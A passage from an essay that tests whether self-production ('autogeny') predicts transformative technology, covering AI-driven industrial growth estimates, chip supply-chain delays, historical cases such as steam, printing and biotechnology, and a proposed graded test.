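| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | Output rises tenfold within a few years |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots directed by AI | Machinery doubles about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that build to precise designs | Much faster than yearly doubling |

If output rose tenfold over four years in the first stage, it would grow by 78% a year while people were still doing the physical work. AI would have to make the average worker about ten times as productive, and coaching alone seems unlikely to do that for a nurse or a bricklayer.

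The yearly doubling in the second stage assumes today's physical technology together with AI that can do all mental work. The physicist Damon Binder reached a similar figure by another method, which he discusses in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how quickly the industries could expand if labour were free and they used their output to build more of themselves.

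Suppose, as a made-up example, that $150 of machinery and buildings, including robots, makes $100 of goods a year. Of that, $40 goes to materials and $10 to replacing worn-out equipment. The other $50 now goes mainly to wages and profits. If all of it went into new equipment, the stock would grow by a third each year and double in about two and a half years. If robots also tripled output by running the same equipment day and night, material and replacement costs would triple too, leaving $150, enough to double the stock in one year.

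Binder considers his estimate conservative and thinks it holds even with heavy regulation. His estimate agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both assume that labour is no longer scarce.

Binder also argues that equipment in a fast-growing economy would tend to be cheap and disposable. If the stock doubles every year, five-year-old machines make up only a small part of the total, so there is little point in building machines to last thirty years. Cheaper machines would in turn make doubling faster.

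Robots would improve as well. Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology becomes twice as efficient every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for AI algorithms. They therefore expect industry to speed up later and more slowly than AI software. Better robots also take longer to put to use, since a company can install better software on its existing computers but has to build a better robot before using it.

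In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose doubling times behave the same way, so that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. After 18 doublings, which take just under five years, the next would take less than a week. But an economy that started with a million robots would by then have 262 billion, more than thirty for every person on Earth. It might run out of energy, materials or room before it reached weekly doubling. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill make a case for weekly doubling times and discuss how natural resources would limit them.

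They also argue that recursive self-improvement is more plausible in physical industry than in software, even though industry is much slower. Copying a factory doubles output without requiring new ideas, while copying a program doesn't make it any better.

### From an AI model to a mine

The autonomous factories in these estimates would have to include computer chip factories. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish between AI that improves its own software, AI that designs better chips, and AI that helps produce more chips. Better software can spread within days, but producing more chips requires the whole supply chain to grow, and people still run most of it.

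A leading AI company usually buys chips that Nvidia or another firm designed and that TSMC made in Taiwan. Each batch goes through hundreds of processing steps over about three months. The factory prints the circuits with lithography machines, and the ones for the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these extreme ultraviolet machines, and it has been delivering fewer than fifty a year. Each one has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from the German firm Zeiss that very few people know how to make, and takes engineers months to install.

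The chips then need electricity, which means turbines, transformers and power lines, and all of this equipment needs copper, steel and many other materials.

| Addition to the chain | Approximate time needed | Work people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of chips | 3 months | Monitoring the process and fixing faults |
| Lithography machine | 1 year or more | Assembly, alignment and installation |
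| Chip factory | 2–4 years | Construction and fitting out |
| Power plant and grid connection | 2–5 years or more | Construction, permits and repairs |
| New mine | About 16 years from discovery | Exploration, permits, finance and construction |

The lithography machines, the power plants and much of the mining equipment in turn need chips to control them. This forms a loop in Hall's sense, but the loop includes a large part of the world economy. A system of only AI models, data centres and chip factories cannot build its own lithography machines. With ASML added, it would still lack the companies that make ASML's tools. The NASA team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and it remains unknown today.

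AI can grow quickly for a while without expanding the chain, by taking capacity from other uses. Suppose AI chips use 10% of suitable factory capacity and their output doubles every year, while total capacity grows by 10% a year. AI would use all of the capacity in just under four years. From then on, its chip output could grow by only 10% a year, so each doubling would take about seven years instead of one.

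Even if robots removed the shortage of labour everywhere, the time needed to build things would still slow growth. Suppose the whole chain could make its own equivalent in a year, but new equipment took *L* years to start work after its construction began. The equipment that starts work today is then the result of decisions made when the chain was smaller, so its continuous growth rate *r* satisfies

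*r* = *e*^(−*rL*)

The doubling time is 0.69/*r*. The table gives the result for several delays and for a mixed case in which mines make up 5% of the equipment by cost.

| Delay before new equipment starts work | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 3 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 year for 95% of equipment, 16 years for mines | 2.8 years |
| 16 years for everything | 5.4 years |

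Mines are only a twentieth of the equipment in the mixed case, but they more than double the doubling time. An economy that doubles every 2.8 years becomes about 55 times larger in 16 years, so the mines begun today have to be large enough to supply that larger economy. Planners also have to know 16 years ahead what the economy will need.

Robots and AI would probably shorten these delays. Existing mines can expand faster than new ones can open, and a large part of the sixteen years is spent on exploration, permits and finance. Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. Still, free labour is not enough for a yearly doubling. Every essential part of the chain has to expand at that speed, or producers have to find a way to do without it.

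### How hard the technologies are to build

Growth calculations like these leave out how difficult each technology is to develop. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) accept that automating AI research could plausibly make AI much better very quickly. But they question whether a huge number of very capable AIs would then build nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years. That depends on the difficulty of each technology, which they complain almost nobody tries to work out.

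They reject estimates of economic growth as a way to predict when a particular technology will arrive, since an economy could become a hundred times larger without anyone learning how to build molecular machines. They also put little weight on comparisons with fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. This proves that physical things can double that fast, but it is no reason to think that robots will.

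Denain and Ho would rather have detailed engineering plans with stated assumptions about what the AI can do. One could ask, for example, how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with a large number of AIs that match human experts and work a hundred times faster. They concede that critics have called such planning "the trick that never works", and that their own examples of success are selected. But they think it is easier to establish a plausible route to a technology than a date for it.

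The criticism is strongest against the nanotechnology stage of Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, because the machines it needs do not exist. It applies less to the robot factories, which are supposed to use current physical technology, but that assumption needs checking too. A robot that can replace an electrician or an ASML technician needs durable hands with a good sense of touch as well as a capable controller. If today's hands are not good enough, somebody has to invent better ones before the yearly doubling can start.

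Binder's work on energy is the only public example Denain and Ho could think of that does what they want. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double within weeks. This result is much more specific than an analogy with insects. But he assumes the robots already exist, so it does not show how quickly an economy could produce them.

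## Whether autogeny is the right test

If autogeny is what makes a technology transformative, the technologies that changed society most should have it and the others should not. We can test this only on older technologies, because the largest effects of nanotechnology, AI and robots, if any, are still to come. We start with three that Hall chose himself.

### Steam, aircraft and computers

Hall places machine tools at the technical takeoff of steam power because, as his 2024 primer explains, steam engines powered the machine tools that built more steam engines. The earliest engines burned so much coal that they were only worth running beside a coal mine. By the end of the eighteenth century they were good enough to drive metalworking machinery. Better metalworking then made possible high-pressure engines, which were small and light enough for trains and ships.

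In Hall's graph, though, a steam engine builds nothing. The capital edges start at the machine tools, which make engines and other tools, while the engine only supplies power. A water wheel could also supply power, and John Wilkinson used one to drive the machine that bored the cylinders for James Watt's early engines. The self-producing system was therefore the machine shop, and steam let machine shops grow in places without a suitable river.

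This loop was slow. Steam power in Britain rose from roughly 35,000 horsepower in 1800 to about two million in 1870, doubling about every twelve years. It still grew nearly three times as fast as the British economy.

Aviation grew rapidly without any loop of this kind. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and the US Army turned them down when they tried to sell it their machine. By Hall's account, investors rushed in only after the brothers' demonstrations at Le Mans in 1908 convinced the public that the aeroplane was real. He says AI had its "Le Mans moment" when ChatGPT came out. This kind of takeoff differs from the closed loop he had forecast in 2008 because it requires an impressive demonstration and willing investors, but not autogeny.

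Computers are an intermediate case. Hall places their technical takeoff at the stored program, but stored programs did little at first to help people design hardware. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew its layout by hand. A modern chip has tens of billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so computers have become essential to designing new ones.

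It is hard to say how much of the progress came from that loop. Hall compares a computer of about 1970, which cost a million dollars and ran a million instructions a second, with a hobbyist's computer that costs under a hundred dollars and runs ten thousand times as fast. After adjusting for inflation, he puts the fall in price at 100,000-fold. Together, these figures mean that the price of computation fell about a billionfold, halving 30 times in a little over fifty years. But Hall explains that smaller transistors are faster, cooler and cheaper. Shrinking them would have been worthwhile even if computers had been no help in designing chips.

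### Printing and electricity

The printing press is a clearer exception. Books are not parts of presses, and carpenters and metalworkers had to build each new press and cast its type. Even so, printers worked in more than 200 European towns by 1500, and Hall credits printing with enabling science and modern machinery over the next few centuries.

A defender of the test could say that printing did help produce itself, through readers who learned from books how to build better machines, including presses. Foresight Institute does count science, as an "ecosystem of ideas", among autogenous systems. But if the boundary can expand to include all learning, every useful technology passes, because all of them contribute to a society that produces more technology. To avoid this, users of the test have to draw the boundary before looking at how the technology turned out. If the boundary includes only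 the presses, the type and the print shops, printing fails the test.

Electricity passes the test in the same qualified way as steam, since it powers factories that make generators and motors. But this loop explains little about how electricity spread. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. Older factories had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Much of the benefit of electricity came only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building, and a faster supply of motors would not have removed the need to rearrange it.

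How much these cases count against Hall depends on how big a change must be to count as a revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history for a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any other on the charts, including those from the world wars, the Black Death and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, which roughly cover electricity and computing.

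By that standard, the only technological revolutions so far are the Industrial Revolution and farming, which mostly began before written records. Both had a self-producing system at their centre, machine tools in one case and crops and livestock in the other, so autogeny might be necessary for changes of that size. But two cases are little evidence, and they have other things in common, such as a large increase in the energy people could use. By any lower standard, printing is enough to show that autogeny is not necessary.

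Hall can accept this, because he called autogeny the key only for "many technologies". But he doesn't say how to recognize the exceptions, so failing the test doesn't show that a technology won't be transformative.

### Things that multiply without changing much

A medieval farmer harvested about four grains of wheat for every grain sown. If farmers had replanted all their grain, one hectare of wheat would have become more than a million hectares in ten years. Yet by the estimate Hall uses, the world economy grew 0.06% a year before 1500, so it took more than a thousand years to double. People ate most of the harvest, and cleared land and labour were limited. Farming did transform society, but over thousands of years, and how fast seed multiplies did not determine the pace.

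Yeast is much faster. If it doubled every two hours, a single gram would grow to about 280 million tonnes in four days, more than the world's annual sugar production. In practice it stops growing when it has used up the sugar in the vat. People have used yeast to make beer and bread for thousands of years.

Computer worms are faster still. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by a worm called Slammer doubled every eight and a half seconds at first. Within ten minutes it had infected most of the machines it could, about 75,000. It disrupted cash machines and delayed flights. Slammer only copied itself onto computers that people had built, but even a worm that built its own computers would have produced nothing anyone wanted.

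The horse may be the most awkward example for Hall, because he names it as the inspiration for steam power. A horse makes every part of the next horse, heals its own injuries and collects its own fuel from a field. It comes far closer to closure than any engine ever built. But American farmers replaced their horses and mules with tractors, and the number of animals fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. The tractor was stronger, didn't eat when it wasn't working, and improved much faster than breeders could improve horses.

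Domestication often made organisms less self-sufficient. Wild wheat scatters its ripe seed, while domesticated wheat keeps the grain on the stalk, where people can harvest it. This is far more convenient for farmers and gives them control over the harvest, but the plant loses some closure because it now depends on people to sow it.

### Biotechnology

Modern biotechnology is the hardest case for the claim that autogeny is sufficient. Hall himself says it already has an autogenous base, life's ability to reproduce. According to his primer, the economy since the Industrial Revolution has doubled about every 25 years, while the bacterium *E. coli* doubles every 20 minutes, about 650,000 times as fast. Companies have sold human insulin made by engineered *E. coli* since 1982. If fast self-production were enough, biotechnology should have caused a revolution decades ago.

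Which of the five premises fails depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is just the bacteria, the second and third premises hold, because the bacteria have a loop gain above one and grow far faster than the economy. The fourth premise, which requires enough doublings to matter, fails. A frozen vial might contain a billion cells and a 10,000-litre tank a hundred million times as many, a difference of about 27 doublings, or nine hours at full speed. The workers then empty the tank and start the next batch from a vial, so growth doesn't accumulate from one batch to the next.

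If the system is the whole insulin factory, it fails the second premise, because its products do not add to its capacity. Neither the bacteria nor the factory makes the steel tanks, pumps and filters, or the people who run them. The industry can still grow by selling insulin and buying more tanks, but any profitable business can grow this way.

Crops avoid the problem of the tank because a plant grows its own structure outdoors. Soybeans engineered to tolerate weedkiller rose from 17% of the American soybean area in 1997 to about 90% ten years later. By then, little soybean land was left to convert, and the farmers were still growing soybeans.

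The fifth premise is weak too. Living cells work in water and are good at making proteins, alcohols and other organic chemicals, but nobody uses them to make jet engines. Chemicals and drugs make up around 2% of the American economy. If infinitely productive cells made all of them, total output would rise by about 2% under the weak-links formula with an elasticity of 0.5.

Biotechnology also shows that copying a product and improving it are separate loops. A bacterium that makes insulin will make more bacteria that make insulin, but this doesn't help anyone design the next drug. Some biological products do help with design. Laboratories use polymerases to copy and read DNA, and the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 some fifteen years later. But Hall compares the DNA in a human cell to 3,000 books of software in an extremely obscure language.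 Biologists can read and edit DNA, but they still have little idea what most changes will do.

If that is right, biotechnology could become transformative once people learn the language. The physicist Richard Jones is less optimistic. In a talk to a meeting on synthetic biology, which tries to make organisms easier to engineer, he warned that the comparison of biology to software is only a metaphor. DNA and RNA carry information, but they are also physical objects, jostled by the molecules around them, so knowing the code would not be enough to predict what a cell will do. In *Three things that Synthetic Biology should learn from Nanotechnology*, he added that new fields win support with a grand vision, but most of their achievements come from whatever has most in common with older work, which for synthetic biology is industrial biotechnology.

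If Hall is right, better reading and modelling of DNA should suddenly widen the range of things cells can make, whereas on Jones's view each new product will still need its own years of laboratory work. The record since 1982 looks more like what Jones describes, though AI that predicts how proteins fold and behave might change that.

### Other tests

Economists have two tests of their own. The better known is whether something is a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General-Purpose Technologies*, gave steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors as examples, and listed three characteristics: "pervasiveness, inherent potential for technical improvements, and 'innovational complementarities'". The last means that when the technology improves, innovating becomes more worthwhile for the industries that use it.

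This also produces a feedback loop. Cheaper chips lead a car maker to develop electronic fuel injection, which increases demand for chips, and the added sales fund better ones. Hall's definition does not cover this loop because it works through sales. The loop can also be weaker than it should be, because the chip maker captures only part of the benefit of its own research and the car maker captures only part of the benefit of the demand it creates.

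The other test comes from *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which studied why American farmers took up new varieties of maize at such different times and speeds. Breeders self-pollinated maize for several generations, which produced uniform but weak lines. Crossing two lines gave vigorous offspring, and crossing the offspring of two such pairs, known as a double cross, gave plenty of cheap, high-yielding seed. A variety bred for Iowa would not suit Alabama, but breeders could use the same procedure to make one for each state. Griliches therefore called the double cross "the invention of a method of inventing".

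Hybrid maize was a great success, but it reduced autogeny. Seed saved from hybrids grows into an uneven and weaker crop, so farmers who had always grown their own seed began to buy it every year. American maize yields had hardly changed for seventy years before hybrids spread in the 1930s. They have since risen about sevenfold, with help from fertilizer and machinery.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, define a method of invention as one that changes the "playbook" for innovation in its field, as well as making existing research cheaper. They point out that many research tools don't do this, and that some that do are narrow. Their example is the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for cancer research, which changed how biomedical researchers work but is no use to an aerospace engineer. It also breeds, so it is both autogenous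 and a method of invention, yet it didn't transform society. Cockburn and colleagues think that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, may be both a method of invention and a general-purpose technology, as digital computing was.

This test is close to Hall's question about whether a GPS unit helps anyone build the next one, except that a method of invention doesn't have to improve itself. For example, crossing maize produced better maize but didn't improve the method of crossing.

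A third approach defines a transformative technology by its effect. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". As he admitted that this leaves a lot of room for judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI would meet it by fitting any of three descriptions:

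- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people widely credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, unaided and at about the same cost as people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

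*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, used a simpler cut-off of replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) thought one category was too crude and proposed three levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. At each level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with its existing knowledge and resources.

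- "Narrowly transformative" AI could cause such a change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare.
- "Transformative" AI could cause a change "broad enough to impact most important aspects of life and society", as electricity did.
- "Radically transformative" AI could also cause radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse social trends that had seemed practically irreversible. This is the level of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

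The table applies all these tests to the same technologies. For general-purpose technologies, it also uses a list of 24 that the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar published in 2005. Where none of these writers gives a verdict, the entry is a judgement based on their definitions.

| Technology | Makes more of itself | General-purpose technology | Method of invention | Level by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
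| Domesticated crops | Yes | Yes | No | Radical |
| Printing press | No | Yes | Arguably | Transformative |
| Steam engines with machine tools | Yes, with human labour | Yes | No | Radical |
| Electricity | Partly | Yes | No | Transformative |
| Aircraft | No | Yes | No | Transformative at most |
| Hybrid maize | Less than ordinary maize | No | Yes | Narrow |
| Computers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Transformative |
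| Biotechnology | The cells do | Yes | Partly | Narrow so far |

Nearly everything here is a general-purpose technology, so that criterion cannot distinguish the Industrial Revolution from electricity. The list of 24 general-purpose technologies includes nanotechnology, which has not yet had a large effect. Whether something is a method of invention has little to do with the size of its effect.

Autogeny does somewhat better in this table than either of the other tests. Both radical cases pass, although steam needed human labour. The others fail or pass only in part, except for biotechnology's cells, which pass. But this result depends on which rows the table includes and what each row covers. Electricity would do as well as steam if its row included the factories that make generators and motors. Adding yeast, horses and the OncoMouse would give autogeny three more passes without a corresponding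 revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also doubt that any single technology ever caused a radical change. Domesticated plants and steam seem to have started the two revolutions, but clusters of technologies completed them. This fits autogeny better than it fits the other tests, since a self-producing system is usually a cluster.

### Mechanism and effect

The definitions by effect get every row right because they describe what happened, which also makes them little use for prediction. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone speak only of a technology's "potential" for each level, because nobody can say for certain in advance which level it will reach. Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His broad definition affected that estimate by leaving many possible routes open, but he could not use it to judge how far along any route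 AI was. For that he relied heavily on long conversations with AI researchers about the remaining technical problems, and he said he had seen no data or arguments that justified confidence about dates.

Autogeny is a mechanism, so people can inspect it before it has had any effect. A visitor to a London machine shop in 1800 could have listed which of its tools the shop could make for itself and timed how long each one took. The visitor would have learned almost nothing from the growth of British incomes, which was still slow. AI is at a similar stage. Acharya, Shao and Xu estimate that firms which adopt AI raise productivity across the economy by about 1.5% in a typical year after adoption. Judged by its effect so far, AI is nowhere near an industrial revolution. But people can already measure the share of AI research that AI does and the resulting loop gain.

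Autogeny has no cut-off, because no particular percentage of closure marks the start of a revolution. A loop with a gain just below one can still multiply the effect of outside effort many times, so a gain of one is not a sharp dividing line either, although it looks like a natural one. The effect-based definitions do have cut-offs, such as half of all jobs or half of all work. These are useful for settling a bet about whether transformative AI has arrived, but they are arbitrary, because little would change between 49% and 51%.

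### A graded version

Hall's test is most defensible as a measure of a system's progress on five separate scales, rather than as a pass-or-fail test. Foresight Institute came close to this approach in 2009, when it called growth rates and feedstock closure crucial to predicting what an autogenous system would do.

1. **Closure.** What does the system still take from outside, and could its suppliers keep up if it grew a thousandfold?
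2. **Loop gain.** How much new capacity does one unit of capacity yield, counting only what the system itself contributes?
3. **Doubling time.** How long does the whole loop take to double, including its slowest essential part?
4. **Remaining doublings.** How many times can it double before it runs out of room, materials, energy or customers?
5. **Breadth of output.** What share of the things people want can it make?

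The formula for the fourth question is simple. If a system could grow to size *M* before hitting a limit, and its present size is *m*, it has log₂(*M*/*m*) doublings left. Griliches found such limits in hybrid maize, and described its spread in each district with a logistic curve. The curve has a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. It looks exponential at first, then flattens as it nears the ceiling. A variety planted on 1% of the land has fewer than seven doublings left, however popular it is.

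The same formula shows why incomplete closure barely limits some systems but soon stalls others. A new kind of factory that uses a thousandth of the world's ball bearings can double about ten times before it has to wait for the bearing industry to grow, while one that uses a quarter of them can double only twice.

Four of the historical cases have a loop gain above one when their inputs are plentiful, so only the other questions can separate them.

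| System | Main outside inputs | Doubling time | Doublings | Range of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm | Vulnerable computers | 8.5 seconds at first | About 16 before it ran out of computers | None |
| Baker's yeast | Sugar, tanks | 2 hours | About 23 from one gram to a ten-tonne batch | Bread, alcohol, some chemicals |
| Medieval wheat | Land, labour | 6 months if farmers replanted everything | About 28 from one hectare to all of today's wheat fields | Food, straw |
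| Steam engines and machine tools, 1800–1870 | Coal, iron, skilled labour | 12 years | About 6, with more to come | Power for almost any industry |

Steam power was the slowest system in this table and had the fewest doublings, but in the seventy years those six doublings took, it changed society more than the worm or the yeast ever did. Speed is a poor guide here, though Hall emphasized it most. Steam power mattered because so many industries could use it, and because it was already a working part of the economy when the doublings began.

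A made-up example shows how the answers combine. Technology A doubles every month and can make goods that account for 1% of the economy. Technology B doubles every three years and can make 30%. Both start at about a thousandth of their final size, so each needs ten doublings, which take ten months for A and thirty years for B. On the weak-links formula with an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite productivity at its tasks raises total output by 1% for A and about 43% for B. Over thirty years, B's gain adds 1.2 percentage points a year to growth. That is a large effect, but smaller than that of the Industrial Revolution, which raised growth from 0.06% to about 3% on Hall's figures.

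Breadth and remaining doublings are therefore the first things to ask about, even though closure is the more interesting engineering problem. Those two questions immediately rule out yeast, worms and laboratory mice. They also show that biotechnology would matter much more if cells could build their own tanks or make a much wider range of materials, but only a little more if they grew faster.

The answers can change as a technology develops, so the economists' criterion of potential for improvement is useful. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would have scored badly on almost every question. It was used only to pump water out of mines, craftsmen built it largely by hand, and it made no parts for other engines. Anyone who applied the graded test only in 1712 would therefore have dismissed steam.
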